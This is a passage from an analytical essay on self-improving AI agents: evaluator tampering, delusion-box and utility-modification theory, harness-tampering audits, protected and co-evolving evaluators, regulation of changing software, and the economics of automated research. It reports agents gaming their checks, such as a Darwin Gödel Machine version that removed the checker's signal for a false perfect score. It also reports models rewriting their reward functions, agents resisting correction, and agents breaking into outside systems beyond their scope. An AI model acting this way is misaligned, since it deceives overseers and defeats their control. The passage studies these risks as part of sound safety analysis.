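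Omohundro's argument leads to a more specific prediction, which an experimenter could test with a coding agent. The experimenter would give the agent a long job unrelated to self-improvement and write access to its harness. One of the agent's tools would have a fault that wastes a little time on each step, and nobody would mention the fault or suggest a repair. If the agent has instrumental reasons and acts on them, it should fix the tool when thousands of steps remain and leave it alone when only a few do. If it fixed the tool in both cases, it would more likely be following a habit from its training. If it never fixed the tool but could do so when asked, that would be some evidence for the third premise.

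## When a program can change the measure of its own success

A program that works toward a score can raise it by fixing a fault or by changing whatever reports the fault. The leap-year program's original rule scored 3 out of 4 because it got 1900 wrong. A correct rule would raise the score to 4, but so would editing the table to list 1900 as a leap year. The program couldn't edit the table because it could replace only its rule. An agent with write access to all its own files could, and editing the table takes less work than correcting the rule. A self-modifying system therefore needs an objective that stays intact when the system changes itself.

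### Agents that choose what they observe

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave idealised agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent replace what it observes with something else. In symbols, the box is a function *d*: *O* → *O*, where *O* is the set of possible observations. They compared four agents:

- A reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of what it observes. The box can show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step, while its average without the box is below 1.
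- A goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and the box can make it look as if it has.
- A prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation, which is easy if the box always shows the same thing.
- A knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn about its surroundings, and it learns nothing from observations it has chosen itself.

Ring and Orseau argue that all of these agents except the knowledge-seeking one will choose the box. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that their arguments are not complete proofs, and that the knowledge-seeking agent's objective is too specialised to be a general remedy. Their reasoning is still fairly convincing, because an agent whose objective depends only on what it observes has no reason to prefer a real success to a perfect imitation that is easier to get.

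### Three ways to value a changed goal

An agent could also change its utility function instead of its observations. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether it does so depends on how it values a future in which it has made the change.

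Suppose that a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and that the agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to. Under the new function every result is worth 1, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose good moves, and it wins only 10%. The change takes effect after the current game. Each game counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a steady value of *x* per game adds up to

*x* + 0.9*x* + 0.81*x* + … = 10*x*.

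The numbers are only an illustration, but the three agents in the table follow the definitions that Everitt and colleagues give.

| Agent | Which utility function it uses to score future games | Whose moves it predicts | Value of keeping the function | Value of changing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Makes no difference here | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
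| Ignorant | The present one | Its present self's | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | The present one | Its changed self's | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent scores each future game by the measure it will be using at the time. After the change, every game scores 1, so the total is 10. The agent would make the change even if it foresaw that it would play badly.

The ignorant agent scores games by its current function but assumes that it will keep choosing moves as it does now. It therefore predicts that it will win 60% of games whether or not it makes the change, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident.

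The realistic agent predicts how it would really play after the change. The current game is worth 0.6, but the later games together add only 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9. The total of 1.5 is much less than 6, so the agent keeps its function.

To keep its goal, an agent must therefore judge the future by its present utility function and foresee how a change would affect its later behaviour. Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect their goals, but according to Everitt and colleagues this holds only for systems that do both.

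A realistic agent can still repair itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version will also choose the best actions by that function. For example, it could speed up its search for moves, because this would not change its goal.

The result has several limits. It covers changes to the utility function but not to the information the function receives, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins. A realistic agent would also resist correction. If the designers of a web shop's agent forgot to account for double refunds in its utility function, the agent would treat their attempt to fix this as a threat to its current goal. For the same reason, it might switch off its own exploration or its learning of what people want if either lowered its expected score.

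The proof also assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that an agent that doesn't always choose the best action can deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself. If each rewrite preserved 98% of an agent's performance, only about 13% would be left after 100 rewrites. The agent's goals can also gradually drift from its designers' goals. The harm from the other imperfections studied in the paper, such as an inaccurate model of the world, did not increase over time.

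### A perfect score with the fault still there

A real case comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a fault in how it used its language model. When the input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and its result as ordinary text. In one example, it wrote that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any.

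To detect imaginary tool calls, the harness recorded a marker whenever it really used a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, a checker counted the call as imaginary. Each version of the agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for avoiding imaginary calls and, once it had done that, up to one more for using tools whenever it called the model.

One version averaged 1.67 by getting better at detecting and removing invented tool calls, a partial but real repair. Another reached the perfect score of 2 after only two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the signal that the checker depended on, against its instructions, and the model still invented tool calls. The false repair therefore scored higher than the real one. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code from the agent while it edited itself, and they found that such false repairs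 were more frequent when the code was not hidden.

A search that favours high-scoring versions will favour this one whether the edit came from a plan, a misunderstanding or luck, so the case doesn't show that the agent was trying to deceive anyone or wanted a high score. The theorem about realistic agents doesn't cover the case either, because the scoring rule stayed the same and only the information reaching it changed. This is closer to Ring and Orseau's delusion box.

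### How common it is

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. For *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) had a language model inspect the published records of several self-improving systems. The model found at least one problem in 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's iterations and in 73.6% for HyperAgents, a later system that also improves agents for work other than coding. The figure was 18.3% for AFlow, which searches for better workflows. The final best agents still had an average of 3.5 problems in the Darwin Gödel Machine and 5.2 in HyperAgents, including some from the first ten iterations.

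These figures include more than cheating. Wang and colleagues count incomplete records and results attributed to the wrong version as tampering, regardless of intent or whether the edit raised the score. The inspecting model also makes mistakes. In a test with planted bad edits and similar harmless ones, it found 74.9% of the bad edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. If these errors were independent, it would wrongly flag at least one edit in about 48% of changes containing ten harmless edits that looked equally suspicious. The true rates could be considerably lower than the reported ones.

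In an earlier study included in *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured false gains more directly by comparing an easily computed score with a more realistic test. The easily computed score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts to improve algorithms. The agents in these experiments were improving other programs, but a self-improving agent has to choose its edits by the same kind of score.

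Self-improvement doesn't always make the problem worse. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) follows a line of agents selected by a numerical grade. On graphics-processor tasks not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for a later one and 32% for one later still. The rate was also 39% for an agent designed by people. The study doesn't identify which edits caused the decline.

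Reward hacking can stay rare during training if people look for it. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, puts confirmed reward hacking below 2% of attempts throughout training. Engineers had already removed exploitable tasks, and they continued to audit the records as training went on. The figure is Xiaomi's own and counts only the cases the company detected.

Direct changes to a reward function seem rarer. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of trials, under training conditions that may not arise naturally, but further training against gaming didn't eliminate it.

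### Protecting the evaluator

The most obvious remedy is to keep the evaluator where the system can't edit it. Lenat did this with part of Eurisko after one of its rules credited itself with other rules' discoveries. Zhang and colleagues suggest giving the system a part it can't modify, which can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

*Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a system in which separate software copies the evaluator, the task definitions and the tests before each edit and restores them afterwards, so changes to those files can't affect the result. Tests reserved for later are never in the agent's workspace. Even with these measures, one variant's perfect safety score was not evidence of safety, because it came from the same tasks that had guided the search.

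A protected evaluator can still receive bad information. The Darwin Gödel Machine's checker relied on a record that the agent's own code produced. A safer evaluator would collect its own evidence. In the web shop, it could check refunds against the bank's statements instead of the program's log. That takes extra engineering, and someone has to give the evaluator access to the bank account.

An evaluator that the program can't edit keeps its mistakes. If the leap-year table leaves out 2100, the program can't add the missing year. When people correct an evaluator, they also have to deal with the scores it has already given. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that a score measured under earlier rules can rank a faulty version above one that is correct under the current rules.

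### Hidden tests and human review

Hidden tests make it harder for a program to adapt to particular questions. *Infinity Machine* (2026), an account of a self-improving research agent, describes four times when the agents proposing solutions exploited lenient scorers, usually within a single iteration. The successful remedy combined a private set of tests with checks on the scorer. The researchers gave the scorer some answers they knew to be right and others they had deliberately made wrong, and had an independent reviewer examine the results.

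Even hidden tests become less informative when a search uses them repeatedly. If 100 versions of an agent each solve half of all tasks on average, and the search tries each version on 60 hidden tasks, the best score will probably be about 66% by luck alone. Zhou and colleagues make the general point that using the same cases to choose an update and to report its benefit can make adaptation to the evaluator look like progress. Avoiding this requires another set of tests that played no part in the choice, and people have to keep writing new ones.

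A person who reads each change can notice that a score rose for the wrong reason. The main drawback is the time this takes. Janus Manager's developers had only 22 fixes to review in six months, but Hope, the copy of Ouroboros that ran for 161 days, changed itself nearly seven times a day. At 20 minutes per change, reviewing them would take more than two hours a day. Zhou and colleagues add that waiting for fuller checks delays good updates as well as bad ones.

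Language models can do some of the reading. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a stronger model found 86.7% of the planted bad edits, compared with 74.9% for a weaker one, but it cost about 30 times as much and raised more false alarms. Having models choose which changes a person reads is probably more realistic than having a person read everything, although some bad edits will get through.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate that must always finish and either accept or reject a new version can accept every improvement and nothing else. The proof constructs a program that is bad if the gate accepts it and good if the gate rejects it. The same limit applies to a gate that makes random choices with a bounded error rate. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to a search that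 only has to find one improvement among many proposals.

Guarantees are possible if the gate tests a fixed number of candidates for a fixed time, but they apply only to that test. Moser and colleagues show that each accepted change in a series can raise the test score while the true quality falls. For example, each new leap-year rule might get one more tested year right and two more untested years wrong.

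### Evaluators that develop alongside the agent

A fixed evaluator can become too easy, and some tasks, such as writing a scientific paper, have no ready-made test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets evaluators improve along with the agents they judge. "Red Queen" refers to a hypothesis in biology that each species must keep adapting because its competitors also evolve.

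The system works in periods called epochs. In each epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents, so their scores are comparable. Meanwhile, the search develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers, which Iacob and colleagues call an anchor. For evaluators that review papers, the anchor is a set of past decisions to accept or reject papers. For those that grade mathematical proofs, it is a set of marks given by people.

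At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the frozen evaluator only if a cautious estimate of its accuracy on the anchor is higher. The estimate is a low percentile of the distribution Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), where *S* and *F* are the numbers of right and wrong judgements an evaluator has made. At the fifth percentile, an evaluator with 8 right out of 10 gets about 0.53, while one with 70 out of 100 gets about 0.62. The second gets a higher estimate despite its lower success rate because it has made many more judgements.

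After replacing an evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one. This avoids mixing two standards but throws away evidence that took a lot of work to collect. The system re-scores old agents only when the search returns to them, and it replaces evaluators less and less often. If the total number of evaluations doubles between replacements, a run of 1,000 evaluations needs at most 2,000 repeats. Re-scoring everything after each evaluation could take about 500,000.

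The approach has worked fairly well so far. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluator. In paper writing, a panel of automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of papers, up from 21.8%, at similar cost. No people judged these papers, so the gain could partly reflect a better fit to automated reviewers.

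The Red Queen system can also correct a bias in its evaluators. One fixed-search reviewer accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. The system collected AI-written papers that an old reviewer had accepted and rewarded new reviewers for rejecting them. It found a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and was 80% accurate on the anchor, but less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer. Iacob and colleagues had to decide that equal treatment was worth the loss of accuracy.

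### Whether the motivation is still borrowed

The Red Queen Gödel Machine changes its evaluators but not the standard it uses to choose them. People supplied most of the anchors, and the software that runs the scoring stays fixed. In this sense, the system's standard of success comes from outside the system, as it does with any fixed external evaluator.

The motivation can still be real, since Bennett argues that an agent can fully have a goal that came from someone else. An agent that used such a goal to decide which faults to look for and fix would have motivation in the sense the second premise requires, even if a person could still change the goal.

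A system that can revise its standard of success needs some way to tell a better standard from a worse one. This complicates the view that a system has motivation of its own only if it can make such revisions. If it judges a new standard by that same standard, one that always returns 1 will pass. If it judges by its present standard, it will tend to keep what its designers gave it, including their mistakes. If it asks people, its standard still comes from someone else.

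Learning from people may be the most useful of these options. Everitt and colleagues mention value learning, in which an agent learns its utility function through interaction instead of being given all of it at the start. The shop's agent could then discover that the owner objects to double refunds even though nobody had listed them as a fault. It would still depend on the owner for its standard, and designers would have to prevent it from switching off its own learning to protect its current values.

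## Who has a reason to build such software

A shop owner who is losing money on double refunds has a reason to pay for a repair, but not necessarily for an agent that chooses its own repairs. The fourth premise, that few people have a reason to supply the missing motivation, therefore needs to be tested separately for the repair and for the agent.

In improvement on request, a person names the fault or the goal and the software does the work, even if the code it changes is its own. For example, a person might ask it to fix a checkout that fails on some phones. In self-chosen improvement, the software also decides what needs improving, as when an agent rewrites the refund code because it has judged that code to be weak.

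Most current systems work on request. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* points out that people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who wrote that "we are not yet at 'self-improving AI'" but that AI now improves parts of the next AI with growing autonomy.

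Many instructions fall somewhere in between. "Find whatever is losing us money" lets the software choose the fault, though a person has chosen the standard. An owner can also let an agent choose what to inspect but not what to change.

### Why self-modifying code went out of fashion

In the 1980s, some programmers still wrote machine code that altered itself, but the practice faded because such code can't run from read-only storage and is hard to maintain and debug. After a crash, the program in memory may no longer match the one in the file. Programs that write other programs, such as compilers and code generators, stayed in use, and people can test their output because it doesn't change as it runs.

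Coding agents have removed part of this objection, because they edit text files and can keep every earlier version. But if a supplier's customers run 1,000 copies of a program and each copy repairs itself in its own way, the support staff still have 1,000 different programs to understand.

Customers also build their own work around what a program does now. Suppose an accounting program puts the columns of its export file in a more sensible order. The change may be an improvement, but the program had no information about the spreadsheet that a customer's accountant uses to read the file, and the new order breaks it.

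People can easily supply goals. The owner can describe the checkout fault in one sentence and usually knows which faults hurt the business most. A program that chooses its own repairs has to infer what the owner could have told it.

### What an unrequested change is worth

From the owner's point of view, the expected value of a change is

*V* = *p* × *B* − *q* × *D* − *R*,

where *p* is the chance that it helps, *B* is the benefit if it does, *q* is the chance that it does harm, *D* is the damage if it does, and *R* is the cost of reviewing it. The figures below are invented, but they show why a request is worth so much.

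| | Change the owner requested | Change the agent chose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of helping, *p* | 80% | 32% |
| Benefit, *B* | €2,000 | €2,000 |
| Chance of harm, *q* | 3% | 5% |
| Damage, *D* | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Cost of review, *R* | €100 | €200 |
| Expected value, *V* | €1,320 | €140 |

The agent programs equally well in both columns, and 80% of its repairs work. But when it picks the fault itself, the owner wants that fault changed only 40% of the time, so only 32% of its repairs are both wanted and successful. Review also costs more because the reviewer first has to work out what the change is for. Skipping the review would save €200, but if the chance of harm then rose to 15%, the change would lose €260 on average.

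The agent could instead report the supposed fault and wait. Suppose each report takes €50 worth of the owner's time, and the owner orders a repair for the 40% that describe a real problem. Each report is then worth 0.4 × €1,320 − €50 = €478, more than three times as much as an unrequested change. Janus Manager's developers had a similar arrangement for its nightly fixes.

Acting first is better only if waiting for an answer would cost more than the difference, which is €338 in this case. That is plausible when a website is down at three in the morning or an attacker is already inside the system, but much less plausible for untidy code.

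Unnoticed faults are the best argument for letting software take the initiative, because nobody can request a repair for them. If the double refunds cost the shop €40,000 a year, even a change by the agent with only a 10% chance of helping would be worth €4,000 − €300 − €200 = €3,500, well above the value of the requested checkout repair. Reporting the fault would still be worth slightly more, about €3,900, if one report in eight was right. So the owner has a strong reason to buy software that looks for faults on its own, and a weaker one to let it install whatever repair it chooses.

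### Medical devices that change after approval

Regulators have had to decide how far software may change after they have approved it. In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device generally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a list of changes in advance, in a document called a predetermined change control plan.

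The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out three parts for such a plan when the device uses AI. The manufacturer describes each planned change. It then explains how it will develop, test and install the change, and what results the change must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA kept these parts when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

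The plan may allow software to install changes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The agency suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for such updates and recommends a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test. Manufacturers should also say whether a change will be the same on every device or vary between hospitals or patients.

Suppose a program examines photographs of moles for signs of cancer. Its plan might let it retrain on new photographs of the same kind, as long as it still finds at least 95% of the cancers in a separate test set. In the terms used for the leap-year program, the FDA has approved a proposer and an acceptance rule. The program could not retrain itself to diagnose eye disease, because changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use.

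A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new submission, as will most changes to the plan itself. According to the FDA, departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction. The FDA's guidance isn't binding in itself, but it is based on binding laws. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises clients that they must carry out updates exactly as the plan specifies.

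### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act puts similar limits on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements. According to *Recital 128*, a system counts as new and needs another assessment if a later change may affect its compliance or alters its purpose. For a system that keeps learning, the only exempt changes are those its provider determined and assessed beforehand.

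These rules don't yet apply to high-risk systems. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the regulation research centre CERRE, gives late 2027 or 2028 as the new start date, after an agreement to delay the rules. Osborne Clarke (2026) dates the amending regulation to 8 July 2026.

CERRE's examples show how hard it can be to foresee the effects of even a good change. In one, a hospital uses several AI systems from different suppliers. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System C uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward afterwards. An update makes A more accurate for elderly patients. But C's designers tested it with the old estimates, so C may now give worse warnings although nobody has changed it. The damage, *D*, can therefore appear in another company's product, where the people who reviewed the change had no reason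 to look.

Small adjustments can matter too. In another example, a personnel department changes how a hiring system weights different qualities and lowers the score an applicant needs, using the supplier's settings screen and without changing any code. CERRE thinks this might still shift the system's risks enough to raise the question of a new assessment. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of early adopters complains that the Act describes a "substantial modification" too vaguely for businesses to know when they have made one.

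Liability is another deterrent. Under the Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes the provider of the new version and takes on a provider's duties. If the system modified itself, it would be less clear who had made the change. CERRE warns of a related problem, that general-purpose agents could end up doing high-risk work no one had assigned to them. It says the present rule is better suited to purposes a company chooses deliberately than to those that emerge from an agent's behaviour, and asks for guidance on who would be responsible.

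Under both sets of rules, the treatment of a change depends on whether someone foresaw and assessed it, not on who thought of it. A system could therefore choose freely among changes that its provider had already tested, but it would usually need new approval to repair an unlisted fault in an unlisted way. A provider can define a wider range of changes at the start, but must then do more testing before the first sale.

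The rules cover only part of the market. They give a maker of hospital software a good reason not to let the software choose its own changes, but they have little bearing on a web shop's checkout or a programmer's coding agent.

### Demand for improvement on request

The commercial case for software that repairs software is old. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) argued from the cost of bugs and of programming that people shouldn't write software at all. His examples of bugs included a number overflow that made a $500 million rocket explode and a blackout that caused more than $6 billion in losses. Using a standard estimating tool, he calculated that a program of a million lines would take $89 million and 5,600 months of work, or about nine lines of working code per programmer per day.

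Companies now pay for a great deal of automated programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was a fourfold increase in output, which the company also thinks is somewhat high.

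One of Anthropic's examples is close to self-repair. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says it would otherwise not have been done. This suggests that many known faults go unrepaired because fixing them takes too much labor, and that people will want more repairs as the labor required falls.

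All these figures come from a company that sells the model in question. Spending is a somewhat better sign of demand than a company's opinion of its own productivity. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August. This figure is also self-reported, and a company that makes its own agents doesn't pay the market price for them.

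METR, an outside organisation that measures what AI systems can do, got less impressive results when it tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 of their time. The AI agents started from an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

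Anthropic has a similar test in which Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model, and its best model achieved a 52-fold speedup. The company notes that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low ones. Neglected code has many low apples, so a business with plenty of it can gain a lot from an agent that would add little to a program experts have already tuned.

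The fourth premise is false for improvement on request. People have an obvious reason to build such software, and they are building and using it on a large scale. The buyers' instructions supply whatever motivation the software needs.

### Letting software choose the research

The evidence on self-chosen improvement comes mainly from AI laboratories, which have unusual reasons to want it. A better model helps produce the next one, and a company that falls behind may lose customers. Laboratories can also test many changes automatically, so reviewing them takes less work than it would in a hospital.

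AI companies have begun to hand over some research choices to their models. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude leads. OpenAI said that month that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It also claimed to have reached an earlier target, an automated "research intern", but said that people still set its research priorities.

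Many startups also began working on recursive self-improvement in 2026. Their founders evidently expect someone to pay for it, but the existence of these companies doesn't show that they have working products or satisfied customers.

Long-running agents are further evidence of demand, though perhaps mainly for software that needs fewer instructions. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work for an hour or more without help, and OpenClaw's timer can keep an agent returning to its work indefinitely. A person can still choose the job, even if the agent works on it all night.

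How much choice a company should give its software depends on how well the software chooses. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The judge favored the model's step in 51% of cases in November 2025 and a newer model's in 64% in April 2026.

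Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher went wrong, so the test favoured the model. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Claude would be useful as a second opinion, but a company that let it overrule good researchers would often choose a worse next step. Anthropic says Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

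Claude does better once people have chosen the problem. In another experiment, Anthropic asked whether a weak model could reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had set the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

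Review also matters more now that code can be written so quickly. Anthropic says that its engineers' review of code has become a bottleneck, because Claude can write changes faster than people can read them. In the formula for *V*, the term for producing a change has fallen almost to zero, while *R* has not. The company therefore has a reason to automate review as well. It estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its Claude website. Such a reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds, so the company might hesitate to remove the human reviewers.

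### Whether the gains feed themselves

If each improvement in AI made the next one easier, the reward for building self-improving software could be enormous. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or more computing power. In their model, this happens if

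(return to research) × (effect of AI on research) × (effect of algorithms on AI) > 1.

Each factor is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another:

- The return to research is how much more efficient training algorithms become, in the long run, for each 1% of extra research effort.
- The effect of AI on research is how much each 1% gain in AI capability adds to effective research effort.
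- The effect of algorithms on AI is how much each 1% gain in efficiency adds to capability.

A simplified example shows why the product has to exceed 1. If it is 0.6, a 10% improvement leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and the shrinking gains add up to about 25%. If it is 1.2, the same 10% leads to 12%, then 14.4%, and the gains keep growing.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models. In their model, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they think it has been rising.

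The figure could be lower if research still depends on human judgement, or on experiments that take a lot of computing. Faster programmers don't help much if they all have to wait for the same chips. One estimate is that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

AI may also speed up only part of the process. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total computing needed falls from 2 units to 1.1, so training as a whole becomes only about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the improved stage needed no computing, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to cause spurts of progress that later fade.

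Other loops could strengthen the effect. A company with better AI can earn more and buy more chips, which help it build still better AI. The 9% estimate leaves this out. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) reports that two of the paper's co-authors regard the calibration as "very loose" and can't rule out a large and lasting acceleration.

The laboratories can have a strong reason to automate their research even if Cunningham and colleagues are right that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself. A company would pay a good deal for a loop that turns a 10% gain into a 25% gain, even though the gains eventually level off.

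### Pauses and the price of unpredictability

The same laboratories have also slowed down. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models after agents got around restrictions in further incidents. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

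These incidents show how unpredictable initiative can harm the software's maker, though none involved software repairing itself. OpenAI gave up training time and a product launch. In the formula, *q* × *D* had become large enough to outweigh the benefits, at least for a while. A model that exceeds its instructions in a test would be poorly suited to choosing changes to its own code.

Competition discourages long pauses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate its pace. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argues that stopping alone would mainly change which company was in front. So a laboratory might prefer that everyone slow down and still have a reason to automate its own research as fast as it safely can.

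For self-chosen improvement, the premise is roughly right about ordinary software that would install its own choices, since most buyers can get more from a requested repair and avoid most of the risk. It is wrong about software that only looks for faults and reports them, which would be valuable to almost any business. It is also hard to defend for the leading laboratories, where a few companies with very large budgets are already trying to delegate the choice of research. If software predicted its owner's wishes better, so that 80% of its choices were welcome instead of 40%, the unrequested change in the example would be worth €780 instead of €140, and ordinary buyers would also have more reason to want it.
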